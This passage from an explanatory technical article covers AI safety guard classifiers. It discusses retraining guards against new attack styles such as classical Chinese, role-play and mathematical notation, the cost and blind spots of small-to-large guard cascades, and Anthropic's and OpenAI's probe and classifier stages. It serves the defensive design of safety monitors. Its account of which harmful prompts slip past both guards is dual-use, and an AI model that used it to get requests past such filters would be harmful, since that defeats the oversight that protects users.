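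The guard in use also influenced which examples its successor trained on. The guard classified each example eight times, and Sangfor counted the example as hard if the guard was wrong even once or its average confidence was 80% or less. Sangfor kept all the hard examples and added a smaller number of easy ones. In tests on two threats, leaving out the easy ones lowered F1 by about 9 points.

The rule has a risk that Ming and colleagues don't measure. If an example is mislabeled and the guard judges it correctly, the rule treats the disagreement as the guard's mistake and keeps the example. Mislabeled examples are therefore more likely to stay in the training set than correctly labeled ones.

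### Did the guard keep its earlier abilities?

Sangfor trained each version from the original Qwen3 model on all the data kept so far. A version was ready for release if its F1 was at least 95 on the new threat and had fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. The table shows F1 on tests drawn mainly from production traffic.

| Threat | Original guard | First version trained on the threat | Sixth version |
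|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Promotion of gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guard kept almost all its gains. Its average F1 on six public benchmarks also rose from 85.3 to 86.8, although the fourth version temporarily lost about 3 points on OpenAI's test.

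The improvement on the new threats is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. According to Ming and colleagues, the tests contain harmful messages that the original guard had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly blocked, so it looks worse on them than it would on ordinary traffic. That can't be true of every item, because the original guard caught 97% of the harmful role-play messages. The release decisions also seem to have used these same tests. The first new version scored 92.7 on classical Chinese, which was below the limit, so it went back for a round of reinforcement learning that raised the score to 96.7.

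In the fifth version, the same corrective training improved F1 on all five threats the guard had trained on, but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical notation, which the guard hadn't trained on yet. A release check that covers only known threats would miss a loss like this.

Sangfor faced 15 new threats in those months, and the automated process handled 14. It failed on the other, attacks in a less common language, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language. Each of the six rounds took 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Ming and colleagues don't report how often the guard blocks harmless messages in ordinary traffic, which customers would also need to know.

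### Passing uncertain cases to a larger guard

A company can combine a small guard and a large one in a cascade, where the small guard decides the clear cases and passes the rest to the large one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds on a probe's score. If the thresholds were 0.1 and 0.9, the question about the frozen laptop program, with a score of 0.12, would go to a larger language model. With a score of 0.05, it would be allowed through without that second check.

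Every message pays for the small guard, and a share $e$ also pays for the large one. With Prem AI's prices and 10% of messages passed on, the cost per million is

$$C=c_{\text{small}}+e\,c_{\text{large}}=15.54+0.10\times46.93\approx\$20.23$$

This is 57% less than running the large guard on every message. The saving disappears if the small guard sends more than about 67% of messages to the large one. The estimate assumes that these messages are no longer than average. Their senders have to wait for both guards.

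The cascade can correct only some of the small guard's errors. Suppose the small guard misses 200 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the large guard would judge those 200 as follows.

| Small guard's misses | Large guard would catch | Large guard would also miss |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard is unsure and passes them on | 50 | 20 |
| Small guard is confident and lets them through | 40 | 90 |

The cascade catches 50 of these prompts and misses 150. Passing more messages to the teacher could catch up to 40 more, but would take more compute. The remaining 110 would get through even if both guards judged every message, because both misclassify them. Errors that a student inherits from its teacher are likely to fall in the bottom-right cell, because the student has learned to give those prompts a low score and doesn't pass them on, and the teacher would let them through anyway.

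Using the large guard to recheck a random 1% of the messages that the small guard decides alone can find some of the confident errors, and would add about $0.42 per million. The 110 errors that both guards miss would still need human labels.

### Choosing what to pass on

As the *SafeRoute* results on WildGuardMix suggested, a small guard's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which messages need the larger guard. Lee and colleagues tested a rule that sent a message to the larger guard when the small guard's score was between roughly 0.11 and 0.89. Over six tests, the rule had an average F1 of 0.35 at identifying the messages that needed the larger guard, compared with 0.50 for their trained router. Calibrating the small guard with temperature scaling lowered the rule's average to 0.17, perhaps partly because the cutoff stayed the same.

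Lee and colleagues point out that even perfect calibration wouldn't solve the problem, because a small guard's confidence can show how likely it is to be wrong but not whether the larger guard would do any better. Giving the router access to the large guard's internal representation improved its choices but made the system slower than using the large guard for everything.

The router wasn't always better than the uncertainty rule. On OpenAI's test, the router scored 0.35 and the rule scored 0.42. The router was trained on WildGuardMix, so a company would probably need examples of its own traffic to train a reliable one.

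### Two-stage systems at OpenAI and Anthropic

Large AI companies use a different rule for deciding which messages to pass to a larger model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small classifiers that find messages about biology or self-harm, which a larger model called Safety Reasoner then judges against a detailed policy. The small classifiers favour recall because a message they miss gets no second check. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

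Anthropic's first stage flags suspicious exchanges instead of topics. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began with a small classifier that cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the small classifier accounted for 77% of the total cost. The proportions in the MiniGuard example are almost the same, with the small guard accounting for $15.54 of the $20.23. Once a cascade passes on few messages, most further savings have to come from a cheaper first stage.

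Anthropic replaced the small classifier in its earlier cascade with a probe on the chatbot's activations. The probe learned from a larger classifier's soft labels, although hard labels from the original training data worked about as well. In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade.

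The system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, down 87% from the original system's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which could include some harmful ones. In their comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% and the cascade without a probe 0.036%, so the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. These rates don't show how many harmful exchanges got through in ordinary use.

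When the probe sends an exchange to the second classifier, Anthropic combines the two scores. On a set of attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. This suggests that the second stage should make different mistakes from the first, so a student's own teacher may be a poor second stage.

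### When the policy or the teacher changes

A student learns a policy only through labelled examples, so changing the policy usually means relabelling and retraining. If a company decides to allow insults, it can relabel as "safe" every prompt whose only harm category was insults, provided it saved the teacher's categories. Otherwise, with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, it has to run a teacher again. Forbidding a new topic takes more work, because the old training set may contain hardly any examples of it.

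Running the teacher again takes fairly little time. At the 3.4 verdicts per second that da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured, Llama Guard 3 would relabel their 97,000 prompts in about eight hours. But a teacher with a fixed policy can't apply a new one. A company could use gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes the policy as input along with each message, while preparing a new student.

That teacher makes mistakes too. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the 120B model judged every policy correctly for only 46.3% of test items. Its accuracy on each policy could be much higher, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would get all seven right on 48% of items. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

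When its policy changes, a company that uses a cascade needs to update the small guard as well as the large one. If it forbids gambling advice but leaves the small guard unchanged, the small guard will classify most of that advice as safe with high confidence, so the large guard will never receive it. Until a new small guard is ready, the company could send every message about gambling to the large guard, as OpenAI does with its sensitive topics.

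Replacing the teacher can change labels even when the policy stays the same, so a training set that mixes two teachers' labels may contain similar prompts with opposite labels. Relabelling all the data with the new teacher and retraining from the base model avoids this. Human-labelled tests for each kind of harm would show whether the new teacher misses harms that the old one caught.

### Licences

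Permission to run a guard doesn't automatically cover training another model on its outputs. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the model is released under the Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. Apache 2.0 has no clause restricting the use of a model's outputs, so gpt-oss-safeguard is a relatively simple choice of teacher, but a team still has to follow the usage policy.

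NVIDIA lists Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the base model for *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, so a team that wants to train on the guard's verdicts should check both companies' terms for the exact version it uses. A team using Sangfor's method should also check the terms for each model that writes training examples, including GPT-5.

Prem AI released MiniGuard under the MIT licence, but that licence can't grant rights that belong to the developers of its teachers or training data. The data's licences need a separate check, which is why da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept prompts with non-commercial licences out of their main training set.
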